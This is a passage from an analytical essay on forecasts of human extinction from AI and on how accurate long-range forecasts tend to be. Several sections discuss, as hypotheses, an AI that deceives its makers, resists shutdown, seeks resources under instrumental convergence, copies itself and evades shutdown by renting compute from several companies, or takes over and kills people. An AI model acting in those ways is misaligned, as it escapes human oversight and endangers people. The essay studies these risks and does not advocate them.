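For that reason, a forecaster can expect displacement and still expect a tolerable outcome without contradiction. If someone gives a 90% chance of displacement by 3023 and a 60% chance that none of the six bad outcomes happens, they must give at least a 50% chance that both are true. The concerned group's medians, 2045 for displacement and 60% for no disaster, are compatible with this view. Participants did not estimate the two together, so we can't tell from the study how many held this view.

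### Why they disagree

Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, because humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on surviving next to something much more intelligent, because many large animals disappeared after humans arrived.

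The skeptics tended to say that AI could kill everyone only if someone built a superintelligence, its goals were served by killing people, nobody noticed or stopped it, and it then reached every person on Earth. The concerned participants said that preventing this would require researchers to learn to control an AI's goals, companies to use what the researchers learn, governments to restrain reckless actors, and all these safeguards to keep working as AI gets stronger.

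The choice between these two ways of reasoning can matter more than the estimates. If four steps each have a 30% chance of going wrong, the risk of disaster is $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, when all four must fail, and $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, when a single failure is enough. Someone could therefore move from the skeptical camp to the concerned one without changing their estimate for any step.

Both calculations wrongly treat the steps as independent. An AI clever enough to deceive its makers is also more likely to be able to resist them, so failures would tend to occur together and the true risk is higher than 0.8%. Successes would also tend to occur together, since a company that understands its AI is more likely to notice trouble and act on it, and this brings the 76% down. Allowing for these links would bring the two camps' estimates closer together, but would not settle on a particular number.

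The sharpest substantive dispute was about what goals an AI would have. Concerned participants expected instrumental convergence, meaning that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and try to avoid being shut down, because both would help it achieve that goal. This would give it reason to remove people, who use the Earth's resources and might try to switch it off. The skeptics accepted that this could happen but saw little evidence that it would. They argued that violence and deception have significant drawbacks, and that an AI that has learned from human writing may pick up human values. One asked why an AI that could live forever would hurry to fight people for a small planet when the universe is full of energy. A concerned participant replied that the Earth would matter most at the start, when the AI had not yet spread anywhere else and resources were scarcest.

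That reply is reasonable, but the danger it describes depends on the AI being in a hurry. Many of the skeptics' arguments were also about speed. They thought that technology spreads slowly and that extinction by 2100 would require too much to happen in 77 years. One of them said his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. These are good reasons to give a low probability for 2100 but hardly justify one for 3023, which fits the skeptics' own forecasts.

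Both sides took the risk seriously. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance.

### What could settle it by 2030

The participants and organizers suggested about 250 questions about events by 2030 whose answers might bring the two sides closer to agreement. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the lab. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

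Rosenberg and colleagues considered a typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If the answer turned out to be yes, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the skeptic would barely move, widening the gap. If it was no, which both thought more likely, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4%. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the expected gap shrinks by about one percentage point, or 5%.

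Even the best test would therefore leave about 95% of the gap, and it would narrow the gap mainly by reassuring the worried if nothing happens. That outcome now looks less certain than it did in 2023, although the self-copying that Müller and colleagues describe meets at most the first of the three conditions. The third condition, avoiding shutdown, is vague. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that it might mean renting computers from several companies, so that another copy starts when one stops, or breaking into secure computing centers, which is much harder.

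The groups would respond differently to some other events because each trusted its own kind of expert. If at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. The skeptics would learn most from other superforecasters becoming worried.

Participants disagreed about how likely explosive economic growth was and what it would mean for existential risk. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the skeptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight said it would make one less likely, because it would show that people were controlling that power. The other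 four thought it would make no difference.

People may also not know what would change their minds. Most participants in the concerned group had not expected new AI policies to affect their forecasts much, yet several lowered their forecasts because of political attention to AI during the study. In ten-minute forecasts, the group treated two escalating incidents of AI killing people as a strong sign of danger. When they spent about an hour on the question, their median forecast of catastrophe was lower with such incidents than without them, presumably because the incidents might frighten governments into acting.

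### What other surveys add

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About two thirds thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

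Different respondents got different versions of the extinction question. One version asked about AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. Another added "within the next 100 years", and a third asked about such an outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the group that ran the survey, says that the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. It points out that if the risk is 5% within a century, it must be at least 5% over all time.

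The median was 5% both with and without the time limit. If researchers had a constant hazard in mind, 5% in the first century would become 40% over ten centuries and keep rising after that. They may see AI as a step risk that humanity will face within a hundred years, as the concerned group did, or they may not have thought about the time limit. The same researchers gave 2047 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. For every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, they gave 2116. If a difference in wording can move an answer by 69 years, it could easily hide the effect of a longer horizon.

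Disempowerment is also much broader than the adversarial study's strict definition of catastrophe, so the 5% and 20% estimates aren't directly comparable, but the typical AI researcher was evidently far less worried than the concerned group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the experts who know least about AI safety are also the least concerned, though people who already find the arguments convincing are more likely to read about them. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the low estimates in a broad survey, but it can't explain why the skeptics stayed near 0.1% after studying the arguments for 80 hours.

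In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the median estimate from 241 models was 10%, and nine tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts disagree far more, but the models learned from much the same human writing, so their estimates are far from independent. As of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean probability of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause. Growiec and Prettner, who cite this figure, also list well-known researchers whose estimates of the danger from AI range from zero (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

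### Nearer dates in 2026

In more recent surveys, superforecasters have moved towards the experts' views, and sometimes past them. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a panel surveyed in April and May. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as affordable AI that outperforms all but the best professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Over nine months, the superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

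In the next round, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). As in the adversarial study, the groups are close on lesser harms, but that doesn't mean they now agree about extinction.

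Some individuals expect much faster change. In November 2026, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Both 2030 and 2040 are within the lifetimes of most people now alive and centuries before the skeptics' median date for displacement.

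Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. He also said, according to the article, that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. If the risk were 10% over the next decade and zero afterwards, humanity would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk were 10% in every decade, that chance would fall to about one in 38,000.

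## The accuracy of long-range forecasts

Nobody alive today will find out whether a forecast for 3023 was right, so any trust in it has to come from how well people have forecast shorter periods. Most of the evidence is about very short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute credits superforecasters with accuracy only "over short time horizons". Superforecasters got their name in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run, where most forecasts were for one to six months ahead.

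Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, includes results from that project. About a year ahead, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% only about half the time. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. But Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or the economy ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and occasional lucky guesses.

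### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) tests this with forecasts Tetlock had already collected, the last of which could not be checked until 2022. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same, and also judged whether borders would change in 40 places through secession, war or negotiation. Fifteen of the participants were experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. Participants had roughly a minute per country.

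The scores below are Brier scores, $(f-x)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The "base rate" column shows the score from giving every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this benchmark is hard to beat.

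| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts clearly beat the base rate at 10 and 25 years. Looking 25 years ahead, they put the chance of going nuclear at 71% to 75% for India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that did, while the other participants put it at 51% to 54%. The experts also gave Iran a 52% chance. On borders, everyone beat the base rate, but the experts did no better than anyone else.

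In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues accept the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps when causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so regular that everybody knows them. Building a nuclear bomb requires certain technology and a strong motive, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Given one country that acquired nuclear weapons and one that didn't, the experts' forecasts would give the first a higher probability 98% of the time in five-year forecasts and 97% in 25-year forecasts. For border changes, the figure fell from 86% to 75%.

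This is the best available evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead, but it is thin. Only three countries acquired nuclear weapons, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects that gave forecasters a chance. The world also avoided nuclear war during the period, whether through luck or because the risk was low. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% and the others put it at 13%, so the experts scored better when no war came. A single nuclear war in that decade would have reversed the result. Forecasts of human extinction have the same problem, because the lowest forecast scores best in every year that extinction doesn't happen.

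### How fast foresight fades

Nobody has comparable data beyond 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues extrapolate that border forecasts would become no better than answering 50% to every question soon after 50 years, while the nuclear experts' forecasts would still be better than that after 100. But answering 50% is a low standard for rare events, since anyone who said that no border would ever change would have beaten it at 25 years.

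A more useful measure is how much forecasters improve on the base rate. As the range of the forecasts lengthened from 10 to 25 years, the nuclear experts' improvement fell from about two thirds to a half, and the improvement on borders fell from about a third to an eighth. If the decline continued at those rates, the improvement would halve roughly every 36 years for nuclear forecasts and every nine for borders. These figures are very rough, since each comes from two rounded scores.

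If the edge halves every 25 years, about 6% of it remains after a century. After a thousand years it has halved 40 times, which leaves about one part in a trillion, too little to measure. For 6% to remain after a thousand years, the edge would have to halve only once every 250 years.

The accuracy of real forecasts may not decline this smoothly. The nuclear experts had no advantage at five years, when almost nothing had happened yet, but gained one later. Treisman has found that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict over the long run than the short run. A dictator may stay in power for years after a country has grown rich, so the direction of change can be easier to predict than its date.

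### Old predictions and strict graders

Another way to test long-range forecasting is to score predictions made decades ago. Muehlhauser tried this but learned little, because the old forecasters rarely gave probabilities, often had no plan to check their results, and made predictions that varied widely in difficulty.

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. Arb took predictions only from their nonfiction, and Karnofsky counted only those about events at least 30 years ahead. Of the unambiguous predictions, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Among those Arb rated difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein one of 17.

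Karnofsky thinks the record of long-range forecasts is mediocre but far from hopeless. In 1964 Asimov made the impressively specific prediction that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground.

Dan Luu (2022) reached a much harsher verdict after scoring people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The best of those with enough clear predictions, Patrick Dixon, got 10% right. Ray Kurzweil got 7%, although his admirers claim 86%. Pessimists seemed no better than optimists. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed this to the 1970s and 1980s. Luu found that the worst predictors tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth or ecological collapse, to everything, and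 never seriously examined their past mistakes. People with deep knowledge of a subject did better, although Luu picked them from memory, partly because they had done well.

The gap between 45% and 7% comes partly from different forecasters and partly from different graders. Luu objects that Karnofsky counted Kurzweil's "weakly true" predictions as successes. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* replies that an event that happens in 2011 instead of 2010 is a very different kind of miss from one that never happens. A reader of Karnofsky's essay complained that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later, in 1961. Gavin Leech of Arb often smirked at a prediction before realizing that it had come true under another name.

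Even under the generous scoring, Kurzweil's longer-range predictions were less accurate. Of the predictions he made in 1999, about as many of those for 2009 came true as failed, but nearly three of those for 2019 failed for each one that came true.

### What the 2022 forecasters got wrong about AI

A more careful test comes from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and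 experts 24.6%.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. In 2024, machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on carbon capture, where it was slow. The two sets of experts came from different fields, but the pattern is consistent with specialists generally expecting their own field to move quickly.

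Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, that nothing will change and that the current trend will continue. Over a thousand years, these rules give very different forecasts for AI, since humans stay in charge under the first, while AI becomes far more capable than humans under the second.

AI has kept advancing quickly since the Olympiad, and by 2026 superforecasters had raised their forecasts of its impact. This speed badly weakens one argument the skeptics gave Rosenberg and colleagues against a sudden catastrophe, which was that the world usually changes slowly. It also weakens the concern that a shortage of training data would soon stop progress. Their points about physical skills and the slow spread of new technology hold up better, because solving a mathematics problem doesn't require physical skills. Fast progress has little bearing on whether an AI would want to kill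 people or could reach all of them.

The mistake about speed therefore can't settle who is right about extinction. The median skeptic already gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, and a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then. If all the danger comes from powerful AI, raising the first figure to 100% raises the second only to 0.13%. If AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2070, and the danger grows with each year it exists, the risk by 2100 rises to 0.28%, which is still about one-seventieth of the concerned group's 20%. A skeptic who was counting on several decades to make AI safe should raise the estimate by more. But the groups disagree mainly about what powerful AI would do, and the tournament has no results on that yet. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term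 risk.

People who are right about a technology can still be wrong about its effects. Before the Second World War, the British government expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within weeks. In the 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil pointed out that Britain suffered fewer casualties than that in six years of war, because bombers missed their targets and firefighters put out many of the fires. Patel replied that a single night of firebombing killed 84,000 people in Tokyo. The planners were badly wrong about the first weeks of the war but much closer to what bombers could do by 1945.

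### Problems that come with a thousand years

Forecasters learn by finding out that they were wrong, but nobody who answers a question about 3023 will live to see the outcome. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares the 2022 tournament's long-range answers to opinion polls. Such forecasts can be partly scored, because a high risk over the next thousand years usually implies some risk over the next fifty. For extinction, though, people can only observe that it hasn't happened yet.

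Over a thousand years, the question being forecast may stop making sense. In 1964, forecasters predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this could have come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. If a term can become ambiguous that quickly, "human" and "control" may not keep a clear meaning for ten centuries, especially if people merge with AI. Someone might think there is a 90% chance that descendants of today's people will exist in 3026, counting those who live as software, but only a 30% chance that any will have ordinary human bodies. That person could put the chance of human survival at 30%, 90% or anything between, depending on who counts as human. "Control" would be just as ambiguous if half of a person's thinking happened in a machine.

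One remedy Muehlhauser describes is to name judges who will decide whether a vague prediction came true. The forecaster then has to predict the judges' opinions as well as the event. That can work for a bet lasting a few years, but a forecast for 3023 would require guessing the opinions of people or AIs that don't exist yet.

Errors also compound in long arguments. If a scenario needs ten things to happen and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the scenario has a 35% chance. If the forecaster's estimate is five points too low at every step, the true figure is 60%, and if it is five points too high, the true figure is 20%. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the true figure would typically be between 29% and 42%. But an optimist tends to be too optimistic at every step. The skeptics distrusted many-step arguments for this reason, which is a reasonable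 objection to detailed stories of how AI kills everyone and applies equally to detailed stories of how humanity survives the next thousand years.

People may also hardly notice how long a period a question covers. Tetlock and colleagues tested this on their own forecasters. On average, answers rose by four percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by eight between 10 and 25, so people weren't just giving the same answer for every period. But most people who started at 10% or more raised their answers by less than a constant risk would imply. The table shows the average answers on nuclear war from 1997, next to what a constant risk would imply if the ten-year answer were right.

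| Nuclear war within | Nuclear experts | At a constant risk | Others | At a constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' answers are fairly close to what a constant risk would imply, while the others' are far lower. Some of that gap could be reasonable, because the others may have expected the danger to fade, and because averaging the totals of people who disagree about a rate always gives a lower figure than applying their average rate. Still, the gap fits earlier research, which Tetlock and colleagues cite, showing that people underestimate how fast risk adds up.

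A proper experiment would ask different people about different periods. The large survey of AI researchers came close to this, and its median answer was 5% whether the question covered a century or all of time. Nobody seems to have compared a century with a millennium this way. The effect could be very large. If someone answers 10% for a thousand years but is picturing only the next hundred, a constant risk per century would make the correct thousand-year answer 65%.

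### What someone in the 1500s could have done

In the 2025 interview, Besiroglu based his doubts about shaping the distant future on a question from Hanson: what could a person in the 1500s, knowing only what people knew then, have done to make today's world better by their own standards? He and Erdil concluded that it is better to work on the near future, where effects are easier to predict, and to keep institutions flexible enough to handle surprises.

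Patel offered two cases of lasting influence. British abolitionists in the 1700s persuaded Britain that slavery was wrong, and Britain then used its power against it. Jesus preached ideals that people still act on two thousand years later. Erdil answered that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. He accepted that religions, languages and symbols can last a very long time, but saw them as exceptions to his view that technology and the economy shape how people live. Patel was willing to let most things change as long as the future avoided a few terrible outcomes, such as trillions of digital beings living in torment.

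Patel's examples show that influence can last, but Hanson asks for more than that. The abolitionists were trying to end a cruelty of their own time, and any good they did for the present day came from their success. The early Christians may have hoped to change the world forever, but they could hardly have foreseen the Crusades.

A better answer to Hanson is to prevent a permanent loss. Aurochs, the wild ancestors of cattle, still lived in Poland in the 1500s. Anyone who had saved them could have predicted with fair confidence that today's world might still have aurochs. Similarly, preventing human extinction has a clear effect on whether there are people in 3026, even though nobody can say how they will live. Protection can still fail within a few generations, however. Polish kings tried to protect the aurochs, but the last aurochs died in 1627.

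### Which claims are sturdier

Some things about the distant future are easier to predict than others. Someone in 1026 could have correctly predicted that people would still be having children, paying taxes and fighting wars a thousand years later. That forecast required only that natural risks be low and that humans have no rival. AI may become a rival, so the same forecast is much less reliable today.

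Claims about physical limits are more reliable than most because they don't depend on who is in power or what people want. For example, an economy on one planet can't keep doubling its energy use for a thousand years. Such claims rule out some futures but don't show which of the others will happen. *Futurism's Track Record* finds that past futurists were fairly good at judging what technology could do within known physics, but too optimistic about dates and poor at foreseeing social consequences. Slow physical and demographic trends are also fairly predictable over a few decades. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and a 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide that year at 380 parts per million. Both were within about 4% of the actual figure.

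A constant risk of 10% per century leaves a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries. That calculation is certain, but the 10% estimate could be wrong, and the risk might not stay constant. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which of these two assumptions is mistaken, and that is easier to argue about than the state of the world in 3026.

Conditional claims can also hold up when unconditional predictions fail. Paul Poast, one of Tetlock's commentators, argues that governments learn little from hearing that Iran has a 30% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, and would rather know how tougher sanctions would change that chance. But some conditional claims, such as "If AI takes over, it will kill everyone", are about as uncertain as anything in this subject. Others are nearly true by definition, such as "If AI systems can run their own mines, factories and power stations, they will no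 longer need human workers." The useful conditionals fall between these extremes, and people can test some of them long before 3026, for example by checking whether AI systems that train their successors pass on the same goals.

Errors about timing matter less over a long horizon. The forecasters who expected a gold medal in 2035 were ten years out, which was a big mistake on a question about 2025 but wouldn't have affected their answer to a question about 2100. Similarly, someone asking whether humans will share the world with far more capable AI in 3026 doesn't need to know whether that AI arrives in 2030 or 2130.
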